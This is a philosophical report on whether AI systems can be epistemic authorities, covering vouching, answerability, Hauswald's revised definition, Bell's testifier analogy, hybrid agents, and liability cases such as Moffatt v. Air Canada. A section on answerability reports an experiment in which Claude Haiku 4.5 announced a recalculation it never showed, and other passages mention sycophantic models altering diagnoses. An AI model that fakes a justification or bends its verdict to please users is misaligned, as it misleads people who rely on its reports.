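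The person who vouches for a machine's output can't pass the responsibility back to the machine. If a doctor disputes a hormone reading and the laboratory's director replies that the machine said so, that is only an excuse. To justify the reading, she must give reasons for thinking the machine is reliable, though she doesn't need to explain everything that happens inside it. Sparrow and Flenady allow that it may be enough for someone with a record of sound judgment to have observed over time that the machine works. The wider community decides who is qualified to vouch, and it can later withdraw its approval, much as judges can overturn a precedent.

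Sparrow and Flenady also warn that people may hold someone responsible for a machine's claims when that person never agreed to vouch for them or had no way to check them. This would be unfair to that person and would leave everyone else without a real justification for relying on the machine.

### Whether a reliable machine needs someone to vouch for it

Brandom imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot is reliable, but Brandom thinks it works at most as a "measuring instrument, labelling, not describing". Someone who hears the squawk can infer that something red is nearby, because such squawks and red things reliably go together. But when a person says "That is red", the hearer can use what the person said as a premise in her own reasoning. Sparrow and Flenady think the outputs of AI systems are like the parrot's squawks.

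A patient who takes levothyroxine can learn in two ways that calcium interferes with it. If her pharmacist tells her, she can start from the claim itself and conclude that she should take the two at different times. If she treats an AI model like a parrot, she starts from the fact that it produced the sentence "Calcium interferes with levothyroxine." She adds the premise that its answers about drugs are nearly always right, infers that calcium probably interferes, and reaches the same conclusion.

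The parrot is therefore a problem for the last step of the argument. Sparrow and Flenady write that unless a person vouches for a machine, its outputs are "evidentially worthless". But suppose the parrot escapes, and a stranger who knows nothing about its training notices over several weeks that it is always right. From then on, whenever the parrot squawks, the stranger has good reason to believe that something red is nearby, although nobody has vouched for the bird.

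Sparrow and Flenady accept something very close to this. They write that a person may observe a machine's outputs over time, conclude that they track some phenomenon and form beliefs on that basis, as long as she takes responsibility for doing so. If this counts as vouching, the stranger vouches for the parrot to herself, and the patient could do the same for a model whose record she had examined. In that case, the argument shows that the patient must have good grounds for relying on the model, but not that anyone else must vouch for it.

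Brandom also holds that the parrot's squawk supports fewer inferences than a person's statement does. It is hard to see why, since a listener who infers from the squawk that something is red can go on to infer that it is coloured and isn't green. She can't challenge the parrot by asking how it knows, or blame it if it is wrong, but her evidence may be just as good as if a person had told her.

A language model's record is harder to apply than the parrot's. The parrot's record covers the one squawk it makes, but a model may never have produced its sentence about calcium before, so the patient has to decide which of its earlier answers are a fair guide to this one. The model might have an excellent record on drugs in general but a poor one on thyroid drugs. A pharmacist who expects to answer for this particular warning has a motive to check it before she speaks. Answerability is therefore useful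 evidence that a claim is accurate, especially when the source's record doesn't clearly cover it. But other evidence is possible, so this doesn't restore the last step of the argument.

### Whether responsibility needs an expressive body

Sparrow and Flenady give their own reason why people can't hold machines responsible. People can hold someone responsible, they argue, only if it makes sense to suppose that she might feel remorse and that others could punish her. People tell remorse from irritation partly by face and tone of voice. If someone said that a machine resembling a filing cabinet felt remorse, nothing could show whether it felt it or was pretending. On this view, which draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, no behaviour would settle this, because the machine has the wrong kind of body.

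Sparrow and Flenady admit that their account of why machines cannot be moral agents is controversial, and say that their argument would work with any account that reaches the same conclusion. That is logically correct, but whether the testimony gap is permanent depends on which account is used. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, whom they quote, describe a majority view about "present-day robots and AI agents", which leaves open whether later systems could be moral agents. Deborah Johnson, whom they also quote, holds that computers can never be moral agents because they have no mental states and no intentions that arise from freedom. Her argument assumes that AI systems lack mental states, which philosophers still dispute. Only a view like hers or Sparrow and Flenady's own would make the gap permanent.

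The argument also shifts between two kinds of responsibility. Remorse and punishment belong to moral responsibility, whereas on Brandom's account a speaker is responsible for justifying her claim or giving it up. A man who never feels remorse can still assert that the train leaves at nine, and he ought to withdraw the claim when someone shows him a timetable that lists it at ten. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that people can at least imagine this man feeling remorse. But it's unclear why remorse should have anything to do with withdrawing a mistaken claim about a train.

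Companies have no faces either, yet customers hold an airline to what it claims about its fares. Sparrow and Flenady might answer that a company consists of people who have faces, so this example is weaker than that of the man. The example of the man is enough to show that the argument needs the further premise that machines can't bear even the limited responsibility of defending or withdrawing a claim.

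### Models that defend and withdraw their claims

Sparrow and Flenady consider this possibility only briefly. They note that ChatGPT could already report, at least sometimes, that a red thing is coloured and cannot also be green, but reply that it could not stop when a light turned red, or be responsible if it failed to stop. They also mention that driverless cars, which do stop at red lights, are appearing on the roads. Current language models can act on their own conclusions too, for example by running code they have written. A machine's inability to act is therefore no longer a good reason to deny that it grasps a concept, but the point about responsibility remains.

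Part of being answerable is being able to respond properly to a challenge, which means giving reasons, narrowing a claim that was too broad and withdrawing it if the reasons fail. In the arithmetic experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could do this to a useful degree, and its recalculations provided much of what people want when they ask for a justification. Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly only imitated this ability when it announced a recalculation that it never showed, because its reply had the form of an answer but did nothing to justify the claim.

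The other part of answering for a claim is remaining bound by it. When a doctor withdraws a diagnosis, her colleagues expect her to correct the patient's notes and avoid repeating the mistake with other patients. A model that withdraws a diagnosis in one conversation may give the same wrong diagnosis to someone else a minute later, because conversations don't normally change its parameters. Some products store notes from earlier conversations, but these usually affect only the same user. The model also has nothing to lose if people stop believing it, although its developer does. It is therefore still hard for a model to meet Butlin and Viebahn's requirement that a speaker be open to sanction.

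A model can thus be partly answerable for what it says. Within a conversation, it can give reasons when asked, and users can test whether its replies depend on the merits of their objections. But it doesn't carry its commitments from one conversation to the next, which Brandom requires of speakers so that others can keep track of what they have claimed.

This limitation might not last. On Brandom's account, a speaker's standing depends on how a community treats her. Developers could keep a public record of a model's claims and carry its corrections into every later conversation, and users could stop relying on it in fields where it failed to correct itself. The model would then have much more of a speaker's role. Brandom also requires recognition to be mutual, so the model would have to recognise its users as entitled to challenge it. Responding well to their challenges might be enough, but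 that is as uncertain as whether a model has beliefs. Sparrow and Flenady use Brandom's account to explain who may vouch for a machine, but they don't consider that it might one day apply to the machine itself.

### Accountability in science

Scientists have to rely on one another for far more than they can check. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, starts from what she calls the necessary trust view, which is widely accepted among philosophers who study scientific collaboration. On this view, scientists must trust their colleagues and not merely rely on them, since a colleague who fakes her data has betrayed the others. This kind of trust is appropriate only toward an agent who can take responsibility for her actions. Scientists also keep this trust under control through training, peer review and records that other experts can examine.

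Scientists can rely on an instrument they don't understand as long as someone else understands it. A biologist who doesn't know how her microscope works can trust the engineers who designed it. Koskinen argues that AI leaves scientists with no one to trust in this way. She uses Paul Humphreys's notion of essential opacity. A process is essentially opaque to a person who, given her nature, cannot know everything about it that bears on its result. The computations in many AI systems are too fast and complex for anyone to follow, including the people who built them. Nobody can therefore take full, informed responsibility for how such a system works, although scientists depend on it much as they depend on a colleague. Koskinen calls these systems "quasi-agents".

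One of her examples is software that classifies images. Researchers designed a small, brightly coloured patch that could be printed and placed in a scene to make the software label the whole picture a toaster. Scientists would probably notice if their software called a seagull a toaster, but they could miss a less obvious mistake of the same kind. Classification can also involve value judgments. For instance, a program that looks for tumours has to balance missed cancers against false alarms. A human colleague can explain where she drew the line and why, but perhaps nobody can explain where the program drew it.

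Juan Durán and Nico Formanek hold that scientists may rely on an opaque simulation if tests show that it consistently gives reliable results. Koskinen agrees that this describes what scientists do, but objects that it leaves out trust and responsibility. She also considers treating a scientist and an AI system as a single agent, but replies that the scientist still could not explain much of the agent's reasoning.

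Peters (2024) responds in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* that Koskinen demands too much. Human brains are opaque too, so if people had to understand everything that led to a conclusion before they could take responsibility for it, scientists could not take responsibility even for their own. Peters thinks it is enough that developers can design, monitor and control a system so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures. He adds that Koskinen's standard might excuse developers from responsibility for products that result from their own choices.

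Peters also compares developers with the parents of a three-year-old, who are commonly liable for damage the child causes even though they don't fully understand the child's behaviour. This comparison doesn't help him much, because scientists need to know whether they can believe the system's results, and parents who pay for a broken window have not vouched for the truth of anything the child says.

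This report takes Koskinen's answer from *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters 2024), which quotes it at length. She holds that scientists can make public everything their colleagues need to evaluate a conclusion, whatever went on in their heads. A scientist who has classified data should be able to explain the basis of her classifications on request. Koskinen denies that software for explaining AI outputs provides this kind of justification. She accepts that developers are morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for building tools for which they can't take informed epistemic responsibility.

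Peters replies with the example of a neuroradiologist who defends a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease by pointing to plaques in one region of the brain scan, describing her training and citing her record of accurate diagnoses. Explanation software can likewise mark the parts of a scan that most affected an AI system's verdict. Developers can check these markings by masking the marked parts and seeing whether the system's performance falls. Peters accepts that some uncertainty will remain, but points out that all empirical science involves uncertainty and suggests that trust and responsibility come in degrees.

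Koskinen is right that a public justification differs from a report of what went on in someone's head. A mathematician may discover a theorem in a dream, and her colleagues still need only check the proof. But this also helps the case for AI systems when they supply something people can check. The physicists who checked GPT-6 Astra's answers didn't need to know how Astra had reached them. Koskinen's problem is much more serious when a system classifies a million images without giving an argument for any verdict. Peters's tests can then provide evidence about which features mattered, but they can't explain each borderline case as a good colleague could.

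*Of Opaque Oracles* offers AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures, as a counterexample to Koskinen. Nobody can follow all of its computations, but biologists can compare its predictions with structures determined by experiment. They still have to trust the people who did those experiments, so responsible agents answer for the tests even if none can fully explain the system. This would also satisfy Sparrow and Flenady, who let people vouch for a machine based on its observed reliability.

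Others question whether trust requires an accountable agent. In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) argue that an AI system can be trustworthy because it has a function, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood. Because the system has a function, there are things it should do, and it is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to do them. Kelp and Simion borrow an example from Katherine Hawley in which John brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His colleagues can predict this but have no right to expect it of him. Users do have a right to expect a diagnostic system to diagnose correctly, because that is its function.

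This explains how a machine can fall short of a standard, but not how it could be answerable for doing so, since a failing heart also falls short of a standard and nobody expects it to justify itself. It also makes a machine's trustworthiness depend on its function. J. Adam Carter objected that a video site's recommendation system might do its job of keeping people watching while it spread conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion reply that such a system is trustworthy only for keeping people watching. A language model trained mainly to please its users would likewise be trustworthy for pleasing them, which gives the patient no reason to believe its diagnosis.

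### Who answers for AI systems in practice

Someone who gets a wrong answer from an AI system may be able to complain to the professional who passed it on, the organisation that offered the system to the public, or the company that developed it. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. Even if Kiener is right, the testimony gap could remain, because several parties might owe a misdiagnosed patient an apology or compensation while none of them could justify the diagnosis.

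Professionals come closest to vouching in Sparrow and Flenady's sense. A doctor who reads a model's diagnosis, examines the patient and tells him that his thyroid is underactive has made the claim her own and must be ready to defend it. But if she approves a hundred such diagnoses a day without reading them, her approval gives patients someone to blame but very little extra reason to believe them.

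The case is harder when the model is more accurate than the doctor, because she may introduce mistakes by overruling it. She could instead vouch for the model based on its track record, but then her medical training contributes much less to the justification. A patient who could read and understand the same track record would have almost as good a reason to believe the model without her.

Organisations that offer chatbots to the public can be liable for what the chatbots say, as a Canadian tribunal decided in 2024. Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after his grandmother died, relying on the airline chatbot's incorrect advice about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. Air Canada denied liability for the chatbot's information. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its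 own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". *Re: Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Low, 2024) quotes the decision's description of the chatbot as "just a part of Air Canada's website".

The tribunal found that Air Canada owed a duty of care to the chatbot's users and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). To award damages, the tribunal had to find that the information was misleading, that the airline had been negligent, and that Moffatt had relied on the information and lost money as a result. It did not have to decide whether the chatbot, or anyone at Air Canada, had asserted anything.

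The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* shows that a company can't easily avoid liability by treating its chatbot as an independent speaker. A legal commentary, also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), describes the decision as an incremental development, because earlier law had concentrated on tools with preprogrammed responses. The case is also a weak precedent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other legal scholars, Hedley (2024) calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

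OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, faces much larger cases. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued the company in separate state courts. Their main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. They allege that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted with violence and suicide or failed to discourage them. They also accuse OpenAI of falsely presenting ChatGPT as generally "trustworthy and reliable". Florida had sued in June, and Texas had sued by 25 October, according to Newsroom America's *Texas Lawsuit Against OpenAI Could Serve as Template for AI Litigation* (2026).

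In a statement quoted in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It said that no system can be perfect, that it would keep adding safeguards, and that it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) points out that the allegations may all concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous.

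These suits rest largely on consumer protection law, so they mainly concern what OpenAI told the public about its product. Like a thermometer maker, a company that advertises a model as reliable vouches for the product in general but not for each result. A court could find that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's reliability without deciding who, if anyone, should have been ready to defend a particular piece of medical advice.

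### Legal liability and the duty to give reasons

Buddeberg, in *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI*, treats responsibility as a practice of justification, which includes an obligation to give good reasons for what one does. Legal liability is different, since Air Canada could meet its liability to Moffatt by paying him, without explaining why the chatbot had produced the advice. Paying would not discharge a duty to give reasons, which requires someone to show why her claim is true or withdraw it. A friend who casually tells the patient to avoid calcium owes her a reason if she asks for one, but would probably owe her no damages if the advice was wrong.

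A human doctor who gives a diagnosis can usually explain it, and she or her employer may have to pay if she was negligent. With a language model, explanation and liability are separate. A patient can discuss the diagnosis with the model, but she can't sue it. She may be able to sue the developer, but the developer's staff have never seen her case and probably can't explain why the model gave that diagnosis.

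Liability can still give her some reason to believe the model, because a company that has to pay for mistakes has a motive to prevent them. How much depends on which mistakes are likely to cost the company money. Moffatt knew exactly how much he had lost and could prove what the chatbot had told him. But a patient whose tablets work slightly less well because of bad advice about calcium may never find out, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to make that advice accurate.

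## Accounts on which AI can hold authority without meeting the requirements

A language model may be right about a patient's thyroid far more often than she would be on her own, even if it has no stable beliefs about her thyroid, no intention to inform her, and nobody ready to defend its diagnosis. Some philosophers respond by redefining authority so that such a system can have it. Others keep the usual concept and look for another way to reason about machines. Still others hold that the authority belongs to a person and a machine together.

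### Hauswald's revised definition

In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), the philosopher Rico Hauswald considers the argument that AI systems can't be authorities because they have no beliefs, and therefore no knowledge or understanding. He responds with several parallels between relying on AI and relying on human authorities. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) summarises these parallels as similar asymmetries of knowledge, opacity and deference. A patient knows much less about endocrinology than her doctor, can't follow all of the doctor's reasoning and accepts the diagnosis without checking it. The same is largely true when she asks a language model. If two models gave her different diagnoses, she would have to choose between them without knowing the field, as she would with two doctors. Hauswald calls this the "subject/2-AI" problem.

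Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, lists the three responses that Hauswald offers. Philosophers can deny that AI systems are authorities, accept that the systems have beliefs or similar states, or change the standard view of authority. Hauswald chooses the third. The other two have drawbacks. If AI authority depends on AI beliefs, the patient can't know what to make of her thyroid diagnosis until philosophers of mind settle whether AI systems have beliefs. If AI systems aren't authorities, she still needs to know what to make of a diagnosis that is very probably correct.

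Hauswald also has a reason, independent of AI, for broadening the standard concept of authority. According to Bell, he finds that people already defer to things that don't count as authorities in the usual sense because they have no beliefs or don't communicate through testimony.

In the version that Mizrahi quotes and adapts to language models, deferring to a model means treating its outputs as indicators of truth that are good enough to justify taking whatever "doxastic attitude" (a stance such as belief, disbelief or suspended judgment) they point to. The outputs are suitable indicators if they are reliably related to whether the propositions in question are true. Bell correspondingly defines an authority as something that provides indicators of this strength. The definition sets no conditions about beliefs, intentions, reasoning or answerability.

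The parallels prove little without the reliability condition. Someone who consults an astrologer can't follow his calculations either, and may accept his predictions without checking them. Her experience is like the patient's, but she has no good reason to believe the astrologer. The parallels show that people *treat* AI systems as authorities, but only the systems' accuracy can justify this.

### Indifference to truth and lack of accountability

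Mizrahi gives two arguments against Hauswald. Language models don't deserve the epistemic respect people owe to an authority if they are "bullshit machines", or if they can't take responsibility for their outputs and nobody can hold them accountable.

"Bullshit" is a technical term here, from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter's motive is "unconcerned with how the things about which he speaks truly are", according to a passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes. Hicks, Humphries and Slater attribute this indifference to truth to language models.

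In *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?* (Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, 2026), Hauswald replies that a source can be indifferent to truth and still be reliable. Frankfurt's term "bullshit" describes a speaker's attitude, which doesn't settle how often the speaker is right. Suppose a museum guide cares only about tips and would happily make things up, but the museum gives him a script that historians have checked and dismisses guides who depart from it. A visitor who knows this has good reason to believe what he says about the paintings. She has no such reason to believe his restaurant recommendations, which aren't in the script.

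The guide shows why Hauswald is right, but also why part of Mizrahi's worry remains. A source that is indifferent to truth can be reliable, but something else has to keep it accurate, and may do so on only some of the subjects it talks about. For a language model, the nearest thing to the script is training that rewards correct answers. Unlike the script, this training doesn't supply the model's sentences, so it is harder to tell where its influence stops. A user who learns that a model is indifferent to truth therefore need not conclude that its answers are worthless on every subject, but she should want to know which subjects its developers could check.

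Mizrahi could accept this but insist that an authority deserves respect as well as belief, and the visitor believes the guide without respecting him. But Hauswald's definition doesn't require respect, and the patient doesn't need to respect the laboratory analyser to have a good reason to believe its reading. If Mizrahi means by "epistemic respect" only a willingness to believe, a reliable machine deserves it. If he means an attitude that only persons can deserve, Hauswald can agree that machines don't deserve it and keep his definition.

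The argument from accountability has a similar difficulty. Hauswald proposes to drop accountability from the concept, so AI systems' lack of it would not count against them. Mizrahi needs a reason to keep it, and the study of organisations offers one. *Is AI a functional equivalent to expertise in organizations and decision-making?* argues that an expert's legitimacy depends not just on the quality of her work but also on other people attributing trust, responsibility and accountability to her. Her standing lets an organisation delegate decisions and establish who is responsible for them. The article concludes that AI has no such standing and so remains a tool whose outputs people have to interpret.

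That is a good reason for a hospital not to put a language model in charge of its endocrinology department. But it concerns who may make decisions and who must answer for them, and the patient wants to know whether her thyroid is underactive. Sparrow and Flenady would see these as one question, because they think a machine's output justifies no belief until a person vouches for it. The questions are separate for anyone who accepts that a user can examine a machine's track record for herself.

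### Bell's objection about tree rings

Bell objects that Hauswald's definition would make tree rings epistemic authorities. The number of rings reliably indicates a tree's age, so someone who counts 80 rings and has no reason for doubt should believe that the tree is about 80 years old. Bell finds it clearly unacceptable to call the rings authorities, because doing so reduces authority to mere reliability.

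The definition also has odd results for people if any fact about a source can serve as the indicator. If a rash is a reliable sign of measles, a baby with the rash would be an authority on whether he has measles, even though he can't talk. Hauswald could exclude both rings and rashes by counting only outputs, as Mizrahi's adaptation does, since neither is an output in the ordinary sense. But a thermometer reading is an output, so instruments would still be authorities.

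Adding a requirement that an authority be substantially better placed than the person who defers to it would exclude trees, but it would also exclude the systems that Hauswald wants to include. Jäger takes "better placed" to mean better able to acquire goods such as true belief and knowledge, and neither a tree nor a language model without beliefs acquires these. A weaker condition, that the source must leave the user much better placed than she was before, would let the tree back in, because a person can become much better placed by counting its rings.

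Hauswald could also accept that trees can be authorities. Zagzebski already allows that thermometers and GPS devices have a thin kind of authority, and a tree isn't very different from a thermometer. Bell is in a weak position to rule this out. Elsewhere in the same argument, Bell suggests that epistemologists made up the category "epistemic authority" for theoretical purposes, so there may be no fact about what an authority is, only various possible definitions. If so, Bell can't call a definition that includes trees false, only unhelpful for grouping together things that people ought to think about differently.

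### What might separate an authority from an instrument

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) observes that people don't usually treat calculators, maps, clocks or measuring instruments as authorities in the same sense as doctors. If language models belong with doctors, the two should share some feature that clocks lack.

Breadth of knowledge does not seem to be what makes a doctor, unlike a blood analyser, an authority. The two do differ in breadth, since the analyser measures only a few substances, while a doctor can discuss all of endocrinology and a language model can discuss almost anything. But a friend who phones from another continent is an authority only on the weather outside her window, and an encyclopaedia is not much like a doctor even though it covers more than any doctor does.

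A doctor can also answer follow-up questions, including ones that nobody has asked before, and Goldman makes this ability part of expertise. Trees and clocks can't do this, but a pocket calculator can within its small domain. It can correctly multiply two numbers that no one has ever multiplied, yet few people would call it an authority on arithmetic.

Perhaps authority depends on adapting to the person asking. Croce requires this sensitivity of every authority, and language models have something like it, since they can explain a hormone reading differently to a child and to a nurse. However, only the explanation should adapt to the patient, and a sycophantic model may change the diagnosis as well. In that respect the patient would be better off with an instrument such as the hormone analyser, which prints the same number for frightened and calm patients.

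Explaining can even make authority unnecessary, since a patient who understands why her hormone level points to her thyroid no longer has to take the doctor's word. A textbook can explain too. Explanations also affect how people see their source. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* connects the reasoning that models display with anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities to things that aren't human, and argues that people come to defer to AI through anthropomorphism. A display of reasoning could therefore make a model seem authoritative without making it more accurate.

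A more promising difference is who draws the conclusion. Someone who dates a tree does the reasoning herself, using her knowledge that trees in that climate grow one ring a year. For the analyser, engineers did the reasoning in advance, when they worked out how to convert a signal from the blood sample into a hormone level. A language model combines the patient's symptoms with her hormone level to produce a diagnosis that neither she nor any engineer had reached. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, makes a related point about scientific instruments that learn from data. They make inferences that scientists used to make themselves, which blurs the boundary between instruments and agents, even if they aren't agents in any strong sense.

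Hauswald could define an authority as a source whose outputs are strong truth indicators *because* the source responds well to the evidence on the question. Trees and thermometers would fail, and a language model would pass on subjects where its answers change with the evidence and not with the user's mood. The definition would still have a problem with the friend at the window, who hardly reasons about the weather. A webcam pointed at the same street would do just as well, so if she is an authority on whether the sun is shining, the webcam is one too, unless being a person matters for its own sake.

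Marchal and colleagues ask what would make an AI agent trustworthy, which avoids the problem of defining authority. They require demonstrable competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behaviour, along with technical systems for tracing where claims come from and verifying them. This standard is stricter than a record of correct answers, but it does not require a machine to have a mind. It is also more useful in practice than deciding whether a webcam counts as an authority, because users who can trace and test a model's claims are better able to find out where it stops being reliable.

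### Treating AI as if it were a testifier

Bell thinks redefining authority is mostly wasted effort. Suppose everyone agreed that doctors and language models are both authorities. A patient with conflicting diagnoses from two models would be no closer to knowing which to believe, because the authority of doctors and that of models might differ in ways that affect the choice. Bell therefore leaves the concept as it is, for humans, and proposes "modeling as a testifier", in which philosophers considering a question about AI reason as if the system were a human testifier, unless it obviously differs from one in a way that bears on the question.

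This is a form of argument by analogy, and Bell takes the conditions for a good analogy from Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science who published an account of them in 1966. With Bell's changes, they are:

1. The human testifier has observable features that resemble features of the AI system.
2. In the human case, these features cause or ground the property of interest, such as being a source to which people ought to defer.
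3. The AI system has no known differences that would stop its own features from having the same result.

Hesse's second condition covered only causes. Bell adds grounding because a good track record is part of what makes a doctor worth believing, and doesn't cause it in the way that heat causes water to boil. Hesse's third condition excluded any known difference in essential properties, while Bell excludes only differences that would affect the conclusion.

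Bell lists many resemblances that could satisfy the first condition. The table gives some of them, along with a way each comparison might fail.

| Human testifier | Bell's counterpart in an AI system | Where the comparison might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | Track record | A developer can replace a system without changing its name |
| Interests and biases | Inappropriate gaps in the training data | Training can also favour answers that users like |
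| Expert assertion | An output marked as high confidence | The marking may not match the system's accuracy |
| Tailoring to an audience | Sensitivity to prompts and context | The system may tailor its verdict as well as its wording |
| Reasoning that laypeople can't follow | Computation that people can't follow | Other experts can usually follow the human's reasoning |

The method works well for the patient with two conflicting diagnoses. Goldman advises people choosing between human experts to consider whether other experts agree, each expert's track record, and signs of interests and biases. These matter because they indicate how likely an expert is to be right, and Bell argues that none of them depends on the expert having intentions or feelings. The patient can look for the same things in the two models.

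Five models that give the same diagnosis may have learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than that of five doctors who trained separately. Bell handles such differences by changing the imagined human until the comparison fits. For a medical chatbot with a flat manner, Bell suggests imagining a nurse who lacks normal emotional responses. For the five models, the patient can imagine five doctors who all learned medicine from one textbook, so that any error in it would mislead all of them.

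Bell's main illustration is an argument that Amber Ross published in 2024. Many writers hold that AI systems must be transparent before anyone may defer to them in morally sensitive matters such as medical diagnosis. Ross points out that laypeople justifiably defer to experts whose reasoning they can't follow. She adapts John Hardwig's three minimal conditions for such deference: the laypeople haven't done the expert's reasoning themselves, they can't do it, and they can't assess the evidence or understand how it supports the expert's decision. In Ross's version for AI, neither humans nor transparent systems have performed the task on the scale at which the opaque system will perform it, transparent systems couldn't practically perform it, and nobody can explain the opaque system satisfactorily in the time available.

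The analogy in this example also shifts, because Hardwig's conditions are about the person who defers and Ross's are about people in general. Human doctors already diagnose thyroid disease on an enormous scale. If that scale is as large as an opaque system's would be, Ross's conditions forbid deferring to the system, even if it is much more accurate than the doctors. That rule might suit a health service deciding whether to install the system, but it doesn't suit a patient who has never diagnosed anything and wants to know whether to believe a diagnosis she already has. Bell defends only the kind of reasoning that leads to Ross's conditions, not the conditions themselves, but that reasoning needs more care about which people in the analogy correspond to each other.

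Bell anticipates the objection that the method answers only easy questions. It can't help us decide which kinds of training a language model needs before its outputs can justify belief, because humans don't go through anything similar. Bell accepts this limit but replies that the method can at least clarify what role a system is playing, after which people can ask what that role requires. To the objection that the method encourages anthropomorphism, Bell answers that a good analogy never attributes to a machine a human quality it lacks, and that some risk of describing AI in human terms that don't fit is worth taking.

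The third condition, which excludes known differences that matter, raises a deeper problem. Bell writes that whether deference to an expert is correct doesn't seem to depend on the expert's intentions or ability to take part in relations of trust. Moran, Hinchman, and Sparrow and Flenady deny this. They could follow Bell's method and conclude that the analogy fails, because for them the missing intention or responsibility is a difference that matters. The method therefore organises the dispute over the requirements for authority but doesn't settle it. And because the condition excludes only *known* differences, it is easiest to satisfy when people know least about a system. A cautious user would want some positive evidence that a system's human-like record indicates what the same record would indicate in a human.

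### A person and a machine as one authority

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argue that AI systems are not experts because they lack understanding. *Experts or Authorities?* proposes that a person who successfully "appropriates" an AI system forms a hybrid epistemic agent with it, and that this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. Trust in AI, and any obligation to rely on it, should then be directed at the hybrid rather than the machine.

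The proposal draws on the theory of distributed cognition, according to which a thought process can be spread across several people and their equipment. On a ship, for example, one sailor may take a bearing, another record it and a third plot it on a chart. The crew and its instruments together work out the ship's position, which no single sailor does alone. Ferrario and colleagues combine this theory with Croce's account of the intellectual virtues of groups.

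To appropriate a system, a doctor must do more than own it or have it open on a screen. For the hybrid to have the virtues that Croce expects of experts and authorities, the doctor has to contribute what the system lacks. She would need to know which cases it handles badly, supply information it doesn't have, notice when an answer doesn't fit the patient, and explain the result in terms the patient can use. A doctor who approves every output unread does none of this. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who stayed engaged with the reasoning.

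Engagement isn't sufficient either, because the doctor may overrule the system when it is right. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong answers that she replaces with right ones, and *s* the share of its right answers that she replaces with wrong ones. The accuracy of the pair is then:

*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The pair is more accurate than the system alone only if *c*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). If the system is right 90% of the time, the doctor must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Suppose she corrects 60% of its errors but spoils 10% of its correct answers. The pair is then right 87% of the time, compared with 90% for the system alone. If the system is right 98% of the time, the ratio must be more than 49. As systems improve, it becomes harder for a person to increase accuracy by changing their answers,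 although she can still help by supplying facts and explaining results.

The idea of appropriation also contains a tension, because the more automatically a person accepts a machine's output, the more the two resemble a single thinker, but the less the person can do to catch its mistakes. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), which Ferrario and colleagues cite, Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. They argue that the notebook is part of Otto's memory, partly because he always has it with him and automatically accepts what he reads there. A doctor who treated an AI system the same way would approve all its output unread.

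The hybrid account fits a hospital much better than it fits the patient at home with a language model. She and the model might form a hybrid agent, and that agent might be an authority for her husband, but it can't be one for her, because she is part of it and nobody can be substantially better placed than themselves. Any new reason she has to believe the diagnosis must come from the model. Ferrario and colleagues allow AI a weak kind of authority in some contexts, and they need something like it to explain her case.

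### Boisseau's attack on the comparison with experts

Many arguments for AI authority compare AI systems with human experts. Boisseau argued against this comparison in 2026, but Majszak and Sartori reply that the objections fail. They don't use the comparison to show that AI is an expert, so a difference between AI systems and experts matters only if it affects whether people should believe the systems.

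Some proposed differences between doctors and AI could matter to patients. Kerasidou and Kerasidou follow Popowicz's account that doctors' authority comes from the scientific method behind medical practice. They argue that medical AI uses a different method and so can't inherit that authority. *Artificial intelligence, epistemic authority, and emerging risks in veterinary clinical decision-making* applies their argument to veterinary medicine and warns against confusing reliable outputs with epistemic authority. If doctors' method makes their diagnoses more likely to be right in unusual cases, patients have a reason to prefer doctors to AI in those cases.

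But the veterinary article also reports London's view that not every clinical decision needs a full causal explanation, and that reliable performance under varied conditions can sometimes matter more. The history of aspirin supports this view. Doctors prescribed it for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and their patients were right to believe it worked. If doctors can speak with authority about a drug whose mechanism nobody knows, a lack of causal explanation doesn't by itself deprive a machine of authority.

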